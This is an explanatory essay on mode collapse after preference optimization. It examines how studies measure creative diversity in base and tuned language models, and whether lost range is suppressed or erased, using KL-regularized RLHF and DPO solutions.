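# Whether creative diversity is lost or merely suppressed after preference optimization

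## How a chat model is trained and how its creative range is measured

Companies build chat assistants by taking a language model that can only continue text and training it further until it answers requests. This training makes the model far more useful, but it also appears to narrow the range of its answers. When a request has many good answers, a chat model tends to give versions of one or two of them, a pattern researchers call mode collapse. The pattern is clearest in stories, poems and jokes. Researchers disagree about whether the missing variety is gone from the model or is still there but doesn't appear in response to ordinary requests.

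Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Each model answered five open-ended prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%, and 88.3% contain at least one of eleven words, including Mara, Elara, clockmaker and librarian. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Elias appears about 900 times as often in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so published fiction does not explain the repetition.

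### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a story so far reads "The keeper's name was", and only three names are possible: Elias with a logit of 3, Mara with 1 and Tom with 0. Elias then has a probability of about 84%, Mara 11% and Tom 4%. The software picks one name at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and moves on to the next token. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why one prompt can produce many different stories.

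The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at every step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at step *t*. Because the probabilities multiply across steps, small changes at each step produce large changes in the finished text. If a story involves ten choices and the model makes the usual choice half the time, it will make all ten usual choices in about one story in a thousand. If it makes the usual choice 90% of the time, that rises to 35% of stories. Very short answers can also lack variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it to name a random city.

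A base model has been trained only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, so it continues a prompt whether or not the continuation answers it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

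Post-training covers all the steps that turn such a model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Preference optimization comes next. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and choose the better one. Those choices train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good an answer is, and its scores guide further training of the language model (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Many developers now add a last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass a program's tests or match a known solution, as in coding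 or mathematics.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained the instruction-following version of its open model OLMo 2 in this sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The institute also releases the OLMo models saved after each stage, so outside researchers can compare the stages within a single model, as Li, Zhu and colleagues do in *Narrative Flattening* (2026).

A tuned model, meaning one that has been through post-training, still writes by computing logits and sampling from them. Post-training changes only the network's weights, which changes the probabilities of its outputs. The model's default distribution is the spread of outputs it gives when someone repeats a plain request many times. The lighthouse stories illustrate four default distributions.

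### Measuring the range

One story cannot show how wide a model's range is, so every study sends the same prompt many times. The studies differ in what they count in the responses. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) uses about the simplest measure possible, the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. Under ordinary prompting, this chance averaged 7.3%, about the same as if each name were picked at random from a list of fourteen.

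Names are easy to count, but plots are harder. Take three one-line stories:

- A: An old lighthouse keeper finds his dead wife's letter.
- B: One aged widower, tending the lamp, discovers her farewell note.
- C: Two sisters rob trains until guilt divides them.

A standard lexical measure divides the number of distinct words, or distinct runs of words, by the total number. These stories contain 27 words, none repeated, so the set gets the highest possible score even though A and B are the same story. A tuned model that keeps rephrasing one plot can therefore do very well on such a measure.

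Researchers usually measure semantic diversity with embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents a direction, so that texts with similar meanings have similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their directions are the same and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Semantic diversity is usually calculated as one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts.

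The Vendi score starts from the same similarities. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where the question is how many species a population effectively contains. They arrange the similarities of *n* outputs in a square table *K*, with ones on the diagonal, and divide every entry by *n*. They then take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which are never negative and always sum to one, and compute

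$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score can be read as the effective number of distinct outputs in a set of *n*. It is 1 when all the outputs are identical and *n* when no two have anything in common.

For the three stories, the answer depends heavily on how one compares them. The embedding similarities below are invented, though of a realistic size.

| Basis of comparison | A with B | C with A or B | One minus average similarity | Vendi score |
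|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Same plot or not | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| Embeddings | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.67 |

The middle row matches what a reader would want, since there are two plots, one of them told twice, and the effective number is a little under two. The embedding row needs more care because the Vendi score would still be 1.89 if all three plots were different but every pair had a similarity of 0.7 from answering the same prompt in the same short form. A score computed from embeddings therefore means little without knowing what different ideas score on the same prompt, which many studies do not report.

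Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) try to judge sameness directly in *NoveltyBench*. They treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would gain something from seeing the other, so a plot retold with new character names does not count as a second answer. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on most of them. It matched the human label on 79% of the remaining pairs. The benchmark reports how many different answers a model gives in ten attempts. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same family, so a wider range doesn't necessarily indicate greater general ability.

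Human raters can also compare whole plots. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, showed raters a reference story and two candidates, all written from the same prompt, and asked which candidate's narrative was closer to the reference. Two raters judged each of 100 such sets and agreed on 86% of them. People find this choice easier than scoring a story for creativity, but human comparison is slow, so most large studies use automatic measures.

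### Base models against tuned models

The question of lost range arises from a finding in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), which compared the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. One was Meta's own chat model. The other three came from Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Of these, one used SFT, one used DPO, and one used the full recipe, which combines SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. All the tasks reward unpredictability.

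In the simplest task, the researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models' answers were reasonably close to an even spread. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Meta's chat model gave it most of the time. The tuned models were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models, or more, by a standard statistical measure. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

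The models then played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. In a version of hide and seek, the program searched the most likely hiding place. Predictable players lose more rounds against such an opponent. The scores below are for the 70-billion-parameter models and show the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

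| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In the last test, people compared four-line poems by the base model and two of the tuned models, with five poems from each model on each of four topics. Base-model poems won for originality on all four topics, but never for pleasantness, and were the raters' preferred poem on only one. Raters' preferences correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This matters because preference optimization trains models towards what people prefer.

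The poetry result is the most quoted part of the study and the weakest evidence about range. It rests on 20 poems per model and measures whether a model's best poem seemed original, not how much its poems differ from one another. The number and game tasks measure spread directly, but generating random integers is not creative writing.

### Similarity within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, published later in 2025, Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested models on requests that people really make. They took 100 open-ended queries from chatbot logs and sampled 50 answers per query from each of more than 70 models, reporting 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help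 page. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers from all 25 models were variations on time being a river.

These figures are less dramatic than they sound. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of pairs of the original answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.71 between two models is about what different ideas would produce. Some excess similarity remains, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as different-idea pairs did. The concentration also appears without embeddings. Of 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues gathered from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. However, people have compared time to a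 river since Heraclitus, and neither team has a matched set of human answers to compare with the models' answers.

D K and Hatzel do compare models with human writers, and several of their models were released in 2026. For the full comparison they used an automatic method that breaks each story into themes, actions and outcomes, and that agreed with their human raters 82% of the time. For each reference story, they tested whether a second story from the same source was closer to it than a story from another source. The same model's story was closer in roughly 80 to 90% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and in 73.9% for Kimi K2.5. When a person had written the reference, a second human story was closer only 30.8% of the time. The human stories were by different authors, so this last figure reflects variety across a group of writers, not within one writer's work. A group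 is arguably the right comparison for a model that answers millions of people.

Newer models from different companies give more similar answers than older ones did. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the chatbot queries from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study used only one answer per model for each prompt, so it does not show whether each model's own range also shrank.

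Most of this work compares tuned models with people or with other tuned models, so it does not show what their base models could do. Comparing a tuned model with its base model is hard for fiction. D K and Hatzel had to leave out their base model because it did not write coherent stories. West and Potts made the comparison on simpler tasks. When they asked for ten random numbers in a single reply, three of the four larger tuned models spread their answers more evenly than the base model did, although they avoided repeats more than a random process would. A model that keeps answering 7 can evidently still produce the other numbers. It is still unclear whether tuned models also keep the base model's range of plots and metaphors, which are much harder to produce than integers.

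## What would show that range is lost, and what would show it is suppressed

Taken literally, "lost" would mean that a tuned model can no longer produce a certain kind of story at all. No model has lost range in this sense, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text therefore keeps some probability too. Some sampling settings do discard unlikely tokens, but they are part of the software around the model, and whoever runs it can switch them off.

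An untrained network with random weights also gives every story opening a nonzero probability. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the probability of any particular 200-token opening is roughly one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. A nonzero probability therefore doesn't show that an opening is "still in" a model.

Wu and colleagues replace zero probability with a practical threshold, which depends on how many attempts someone is willing to make. If a kind of output has probability *s* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

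$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

A plot that turns up on average once in 1,000 stories has a 1% chance of appearing in ten attempts and a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000. If a plot never appears in *n* attempts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. For example, a model that writes a train robbery once in every 400 stories on average could still produce 1,000 stories without one.

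The number of attempts can even reverse a comparison. Wu and colleagues tested reasoning models before and after RLVR. On a leg-counting puzzle, one trained model solved 28% of the questions in a single attempt, while the model it started from solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%. The same arithmetic applies to stories, even though they have no correct answer, so a few samples are weak evidence of what a model can write. A useful test would measure how much effort it takes to get varied stories of a quality readers would accept.

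### A scale of effort

Range is suppressed if it is missing from the model's default output distribution but a prompt or sampling setting can bring it out without supplying the ideas. It is latent if prompts and sampling settings do not bring it out but a small internal edit or a few training steps restore it. It is lost if the model can regain it only by learning it again from new examples. All three terms apply only to variety that the base model had.

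| Kind of range | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | A general request or a new sampling setting, with no plots in it, brings back the base model's variety in readable stories | The new ideas all come from the prompt, or the stories fall apart as they become more varied |
| Latent | Prompts and sampling fail, but a small internal edit, or brief training on other material, brings the variety back | A better prompt works after all, or only plots from the training material appear |
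| Lost | Every cheaper method fails, and the plots return only after training on examples of them | Any cheaper method brings them back |

A wide gap in diversity between a base model and its tuned version does not show whether range was lost or suppressed. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports such a gap for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. On 200 factual questions with ten answers each, the base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups per question and the tuned model's into 3.58. The gap would look the same if training had erased the other answers, though the paper may be right to conclude that alignment "suppresses" the base model's diversity. The paper also groups answers by shared word pairs, so a rephrased answer can count as a new one.

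One prompt that restores the range is enough to show that it was suppressed. Loss is harder to show because a better prompt might exist, however many have failed. A claim of loss is therefore always provisional, and it means little unless the researchers report what they tried and how many samples they took.

Latent range is harder to tell apart from lost range, because training can teach a model something new as well as uncover something old, and because "a few steps" is not a fixed number. The best safeguard is to keep the missing material out of the training examples. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, came close to this with cultural values. They distinguished a narrow default from a weakened ability to follow a request for another view. They restored much of that ability by training only on questions about which answer expressed which view.

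### The same vanished woman

Suppose someone asks a tuned model 1,000 times for the opening of a mystery, and every opening is about a young woman in a red coat who has vanished from a railway station. The base model also wrote about vanished women, but it wrote about forged wills, poisoned wells and a bishop who confesses to a murder before it happens as well. A reader counts 60 different situations among the base model's readable openings. This hypothetical case is an extreme version of the lighthouse stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected.

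The researcher now asks for "an opening unlike the one you would usually write". Forged wills and poisoned wells begin to turn up, and after enough fresh conversations most of the 60 situations have appeared. The request mentioned none of them, so this range was suppressed.

Suppose instead that every such request brings the woman back in a different coat, and that higher temperatures garble the sentences before they change the plot. The researcher then trains the model for fifty steps on varied recipes and wedding speeches, and the poisoned wells return. Nothing in the new material concerned a crime, so the training can hardly have taught the model these situations, which were already latent in it.

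In the worst case, the model still opens with the woman in the station after the researcher has tried every recipe and internal edit. The researcher then trains it on a collection of mysteries. Afterwards it writes about forged wills, which are in the collection, but never about the confessing bishop, who isn't. The model has relearned some openings without regaining the rest of its old range, as one would expect if that range was lost.

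A real result would probably be mixed. For example, 45 of the 60 situations might come back with a prompt, 10 with light training, and 5 not at all. The three labels apply to parts of a model's range, so all three can apply to the same model.

### What can look like recovery

In the first outcome, it mattered that the request contained no plots. If the researcher had asked for an opening about a forged will, the tuned model would very likely have written one. That would show that it can still write the scene, but the idea would have come from the researcher. Adding a random noun to each request raises the same problem, because the stories will differ but much of the variety will come from the nouns. A fair test uses the same wording every time, on many topics, and checks whether the ideas in the stories were already in the prompt. Direct requests are more informative when they fail, because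 a model that cannot write a decent forged-will opening even on request has probably lost more than the tendency to suggest one.

Many studies of remedies compare a new prompt with the tuned model's ordinary output, and this comparison alone cannot show recovery. Say the semantic diversity of the tuned model's stories is 0.20 and a new prompt raises it to 0.30. The share of the gap that the prompt has closed is

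$$\frac{D_{\text{prompt}} - D_{\text{tuned}}}{D_{\text{base}} - D_{\text{tuned}}}$$

If a prompt raises the tuned model's diversity score from 0.20 to 0.30, we need the base model's score to tell how much of the gap the prompt has closed. If the base model scores 0.30, the prompt has closed the whole gap. If it scores 0.60, the prompt has closed a quarter. Even matching scores are not conclusive, since the prompt might have produced new situations and none of the base model's. Testing the prompt on the base model also helps. If the base model's stories become just as much more varied, the prompt adds variety in general and may have little to do with undoing post-training.

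A base model's range is hard to measure because the model does not reliably follow requests. Researchers often include a few examples in the prompt, but these influence what the model writes, so its score depends partly on how it was prompted.

Variety within one reply is also different from variety between replies. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) separates the two and examines whether alignment trades one for the other, since tuned models write longer answers that can hold more points of view. A model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier items, but it might give everyone the same five quite different mystery openings. 100 lists would then contain only five openings in all, which is still useful to a writer who wants options but far fewer than the base model's 60. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for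 several answers at once, so testing the method would require measuring variety between replies as well as within them, by drawing a single answer from each of many replies and seeing how much those differ.

### Counting only the good outputs

The remaining problem is noise, which affects the base model most. An embedding measure scores a base model's drift into unrelated text as diversity, so some of the range that tuned models seem to have lost may never have been useful.

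Shypula, Li and colleagues therefore built quality into their measure of diversity in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025). They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half of the study used computer programs, where quality and sameness are easy to check. They rewrote 108 competition problems so that each described the input but left the program's purpose open, and each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program counted as valid if it returned a result without an error on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on at least one test input.

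On this measure, called effective semantic diversity, the tuned models scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher than the base models, and preference-tuned models scored about 0.8 higher than SFT models. But the preference-tuned models' valid programs were more repetitive than the SFT models' valid programs. The preference-tuned models scored higher because many more of their programs were valid.

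For stories, Shypula and colleagues used 100 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated the quality *V* of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The effective diversity of a pair is

$$V(a) \times V(b) \times \bigl(1 - \text{Sim}(a, b)\bigr)$$

Two stories score well only if both are good and they differ from each other. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models when the prompt included no examples, multiplied by 100:

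| Model | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Tulu, DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| Meta's chat model | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

SFT improved the stories and kept nearly all of their variety. DPO improved the stories much more but cut the difference between them by over half. The gain in quality offset the loss of variety, so effective diversity stayed almost the same as in the base model. Meta's chat model had much lower effective diversity than the base model, even though its stories were better.

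Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference tuning increases effective diversity in creative writing, but in their raw scores the whole gain comes from SFT. Averaged over the four base models and three styles of prompt, effective diversity is 9.1 for the base models, 16.9 for the Tulu models after SFT and still 16.9 after DPO. Their statistical summary lists a large improvement from SFT to DPO, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. In a smaller follow-up with ten more story prompts, the difference between SFT and DPO was not statistically significant.

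The story scores also depend on how heavily the formula weights quality. It multiplies two quality ratings, so a model whose stories are 1.6 times as good can be less than half as varied and still get the same score. The ratings themselves come from a tuned model, which may favour the polished style that tuned models share. Even so, the rise in quality is probably real. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that post-training cut the semantic diversity of Olmo 3's stories by about 63%, while an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

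These results undercut the claim that tuned models are less useful for creative work. Someone who wants a few good and different stories may do as well with a tuned model as with its base model, or better. The results also mean that a raw diversity gap overstates what training removed. But they do not show that the base model's range survived, because a model can produce more good stories per batch while drawing on far fewer ideas.

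A base model might spread its stories evenly over 100 plots but write a readable one only 20% of the time, while a tuned model uses only ten plots and succeeds 95% of the time. In 32 attempts, the number Shypula and colleagues used, the tuned model would produce between nine and ten different readable plots on average, and the base model about six. In 1,000 attempts, the tuned model would still produce ten, and the base model about 86. The tuned model has the higher count at 32 attempts even though 90 plots are missing from its stories, and neither count shows whether a prompt would bring them back.

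## How preference optimization narrows a model's output

The objective of preference optimization has an exact solution, so one can calculate how often a perfectly trained model would give each answer. Comparing those probabilities with the model's probabilities before optimization shows what kind of narrowing to expect. Some kinds allow the original probabilities to be recovered from the new ones, while others overwrite them.

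### The objective and its solution

In RLHF, the developer looks for the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, *y* is a complete answer, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The first term is the average score *r* that the reward model gives to the model's answers. The reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

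$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and large when the new model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without the penalty, the optimal model would always give the single highest-scoring answer, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

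With the penalty, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the equation for *r* and put the result into the objective, which becomes β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second part depends on π, and it costs nothing exactly when π equals π\*. DPO has the same solution.

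An answer's new probability is therefore its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In practice, training moves the model toward this solution but usually stops short of it, so the final probabilities may differ from the formula.

### A bias towards typical text

In the paper that introduced verbalized sampling as a remedy, Zhang and colleagues use this solution to explain why mode collapse happens. Psychologists have found that people like familiar things more, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and better. If raters carry these habits into their comparisons, they will tend to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

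$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + c(x)$$

The first term is the answer's real quality. The second uses the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Putting this reward into the solution turns the typicality term into an extra power of π<sub>ref</sub>:

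$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

Here γ is 1 + α/β. Answers of equal quality have the same exponential factor, so their probabilities are proportional to π<sub>ref</sub> raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which gives the most typical of these answers a larger share of the probability than they had before.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the answer that a base model found more probable also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using a second base model, GLM 4.5 (standard errors of about 0.07). Raising an answer's typicality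 from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer is probably both more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one, so part of α may reflect a reasonable preference for clarity. In four other preference datasets, raters chose the more probable answer about 54 to 62% of the time, but those comparisons did not control for correctness, and the rater in one dataset was GPT-4. There is good evidence for some preference for typical text, but it is less certain how much of that preference is bias and how strong it is for stories.

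For example, suppose there are three equally good stories, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, which makes γ = 6.7.

| Story | Probability in the reference model | Probability after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse keeper | 0.5 | 0.966 |
| Forged will | 0.3 | 0.032 |
| Train robbery | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The effective number of stories, calculated from entropy as in the Vendi score, falls from 2.8 to 1.2. On average, it would take about 480 requests to get one story about a train robbery.

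These values are only illustrative. α depends on the scale of the ratings, so doubling every reward would double it. Zhang and colleagues also estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The difference matters a great deal for long texts. If raters respond to the average, the same α in a 300-token story gives a γ of about 1.02 instead of 6.7, which would hardly change the table. The HelpSteer result is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

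Raising probabilities to a power keeps them in the same order and can be reversed. Raising 0.966, 0.032 and 0.002 to the power 1/6.7 and rescaling them gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, apart from rounding. A higher sampling temperature has a similar effect, one token at a time. If typicality bias were the whole explanation, the missing variety would be suppressed rather than erased.

A power transformation preserves the probability ranking of whole texts, but it can change the ranking of plots. Suppose a model tells one plot in a single set wording with probability 0.2, and another in 40 different wordings with probability 0.02 each. The second plot accounts for 80% of the stories. If γ is 2, its share drops to 29%, because squaring reduces the small probabilities by a larger factor than the large one. The transformation can thus favour plots with stock phrasing over plots that were originally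 more common, even though it is reversible.

The reference model has usually already been through SFT, which adds a further complication. If raters' sense of typical text matches the base model rather than the SFT model, the solution multiplies the SFT model's probability by a power of the base model's. Undoing that exactly would require both models' probabilities.

### Small majorities become large ones

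Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from disagreement between raters instead of a shared bias. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the difference between two scores equals the log of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If a share *p* of raters prefers *y* to *y′*, the solution gives

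$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds that raters prefer one answer over another to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer the first, a model optimized with a β of 0.1 gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time, so the preferences of the other 20% have almost no effect on what it writes.

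They suggest that the same thing happens to arbitrary choices, such as which of two synonyms to use, but the size of the effect depends on β. A split of 51 to 49 becomes about 60 to 40 when β is 0.1, but 98 to 2 when β is 0.01. The formula also helps estimate how much typicality bias might matter. In the HelpSteer pairs, one standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 with the Llama base model. When β is 0.1, the formula raises this to the tenth power, which gives a factor of 33 whatever the length of the answer.

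Giving extra weight to the majority can be useful when raters make random mistakes. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be noise. A model that reproduced every split would also reproduce the errors. The case for following the majority so closely is weaker for stories, where readers' tastes really differ.

Their proposed remedy changes the objective. The KL penalty combines two quantities:

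$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The entropy *H*(π) measures how widely the model spreads its answers. The cross-entropy *H*(π, π<sub>ref</sub>) is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds improbable. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from the reference model therefore also weakens the incentive for variety. Soft Preference Learning keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight, written here as λ:

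$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\lambda} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the ordinary solution raised to the power β/λ. Setting λ higher than β flattens the probabilities of whole answers, so it can reverse sharpening like that in the three-story example. With λ at 6.7 times β, the optimal probabilities would return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and measured variety across 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared it with DPO at different temperatures on nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off on all nine, and on six it also did better than every other sampling method they tried. Asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model often reused the doctor's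 name and the family relationship. Soft Preference Learning produced more variety, with far fewer broken words than a high temperature did.

This is good evidence that the usual penalty causes some of the narrowing, since changing it changes the result. But the researchers applied their method during training, to a model that had already been through post-training. They showed how to prevent further narrowing, not how to recover range that a finished model no longer shows.

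### When rewards differ

The three stories in the earlier example were equally good, but a reward model gives almost every story a slightly different score. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what such differences do to the solution. For any two answers to the same prompt,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

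Suppose the reference model gives two stories equally often, and one of them scores 0.1 higher. The optimized model gives the higher-scoring story 2.7 times as often when β is 0.1 and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.01. At 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio is more than 10<sup>43</sup>. Nobody could then find the other story by repeating the prompt, even if the difference in score was an accident of the reward model's training.

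Reward gaps can also change which answer is most likely. Suppose the reference model writes a lighthouse story with probability 0.5 and a train robbery with probability 0.2, but the robbery's reward is 0.1 higher. At a β of 0.01, the optimized model writes the robbery almost 9,000 times as often as the lighthouse story. Flattening these probabilities would bring them closer together but leave the robbery more likely. Restoring the reference model's probabilities would require knowing each story's reward and removing its effect.

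Even so, the solution applies to each prompt separately. An extreme ratio for "Write a story" doesn't determine how the model responds to a request for an unusual story, because the possible answers to that prompt differ. When the formula shows that repeating one prompt is hopeless, a different prompt may still work.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings the optimal solution is often unimodal, meaning that one kind of high-scoring answer takes nearly all the probability. The later version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), describes this concentration as occurring whichever optimization algorithm is used. A better optimizer would not help, because it would only get closer to the same narrow solution.

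Their conclusion covers two different cases. When rewards are unequal and β is small, optimization removes variety that the reference model had. When rewards are equal, as in RLVR when every correct answer scores 1, the reward term cancels, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers stays the same as in the reference model at every value of β. Training therefore fails to widen the range of correct answers, but the solution itself does not narrow it.

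Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that more preference data would not remove these effects, because they come from the objective itself. Instruction tuning instead trains the model to match the distribution of the example answers. The paper measures variety by the probability that two answers to the same prompt are the same. It proves that this probability for the model differs from that for the example distribution by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. As the model learns to match the examples, its variety must therefore approach theirs, even if the examples are narrow.

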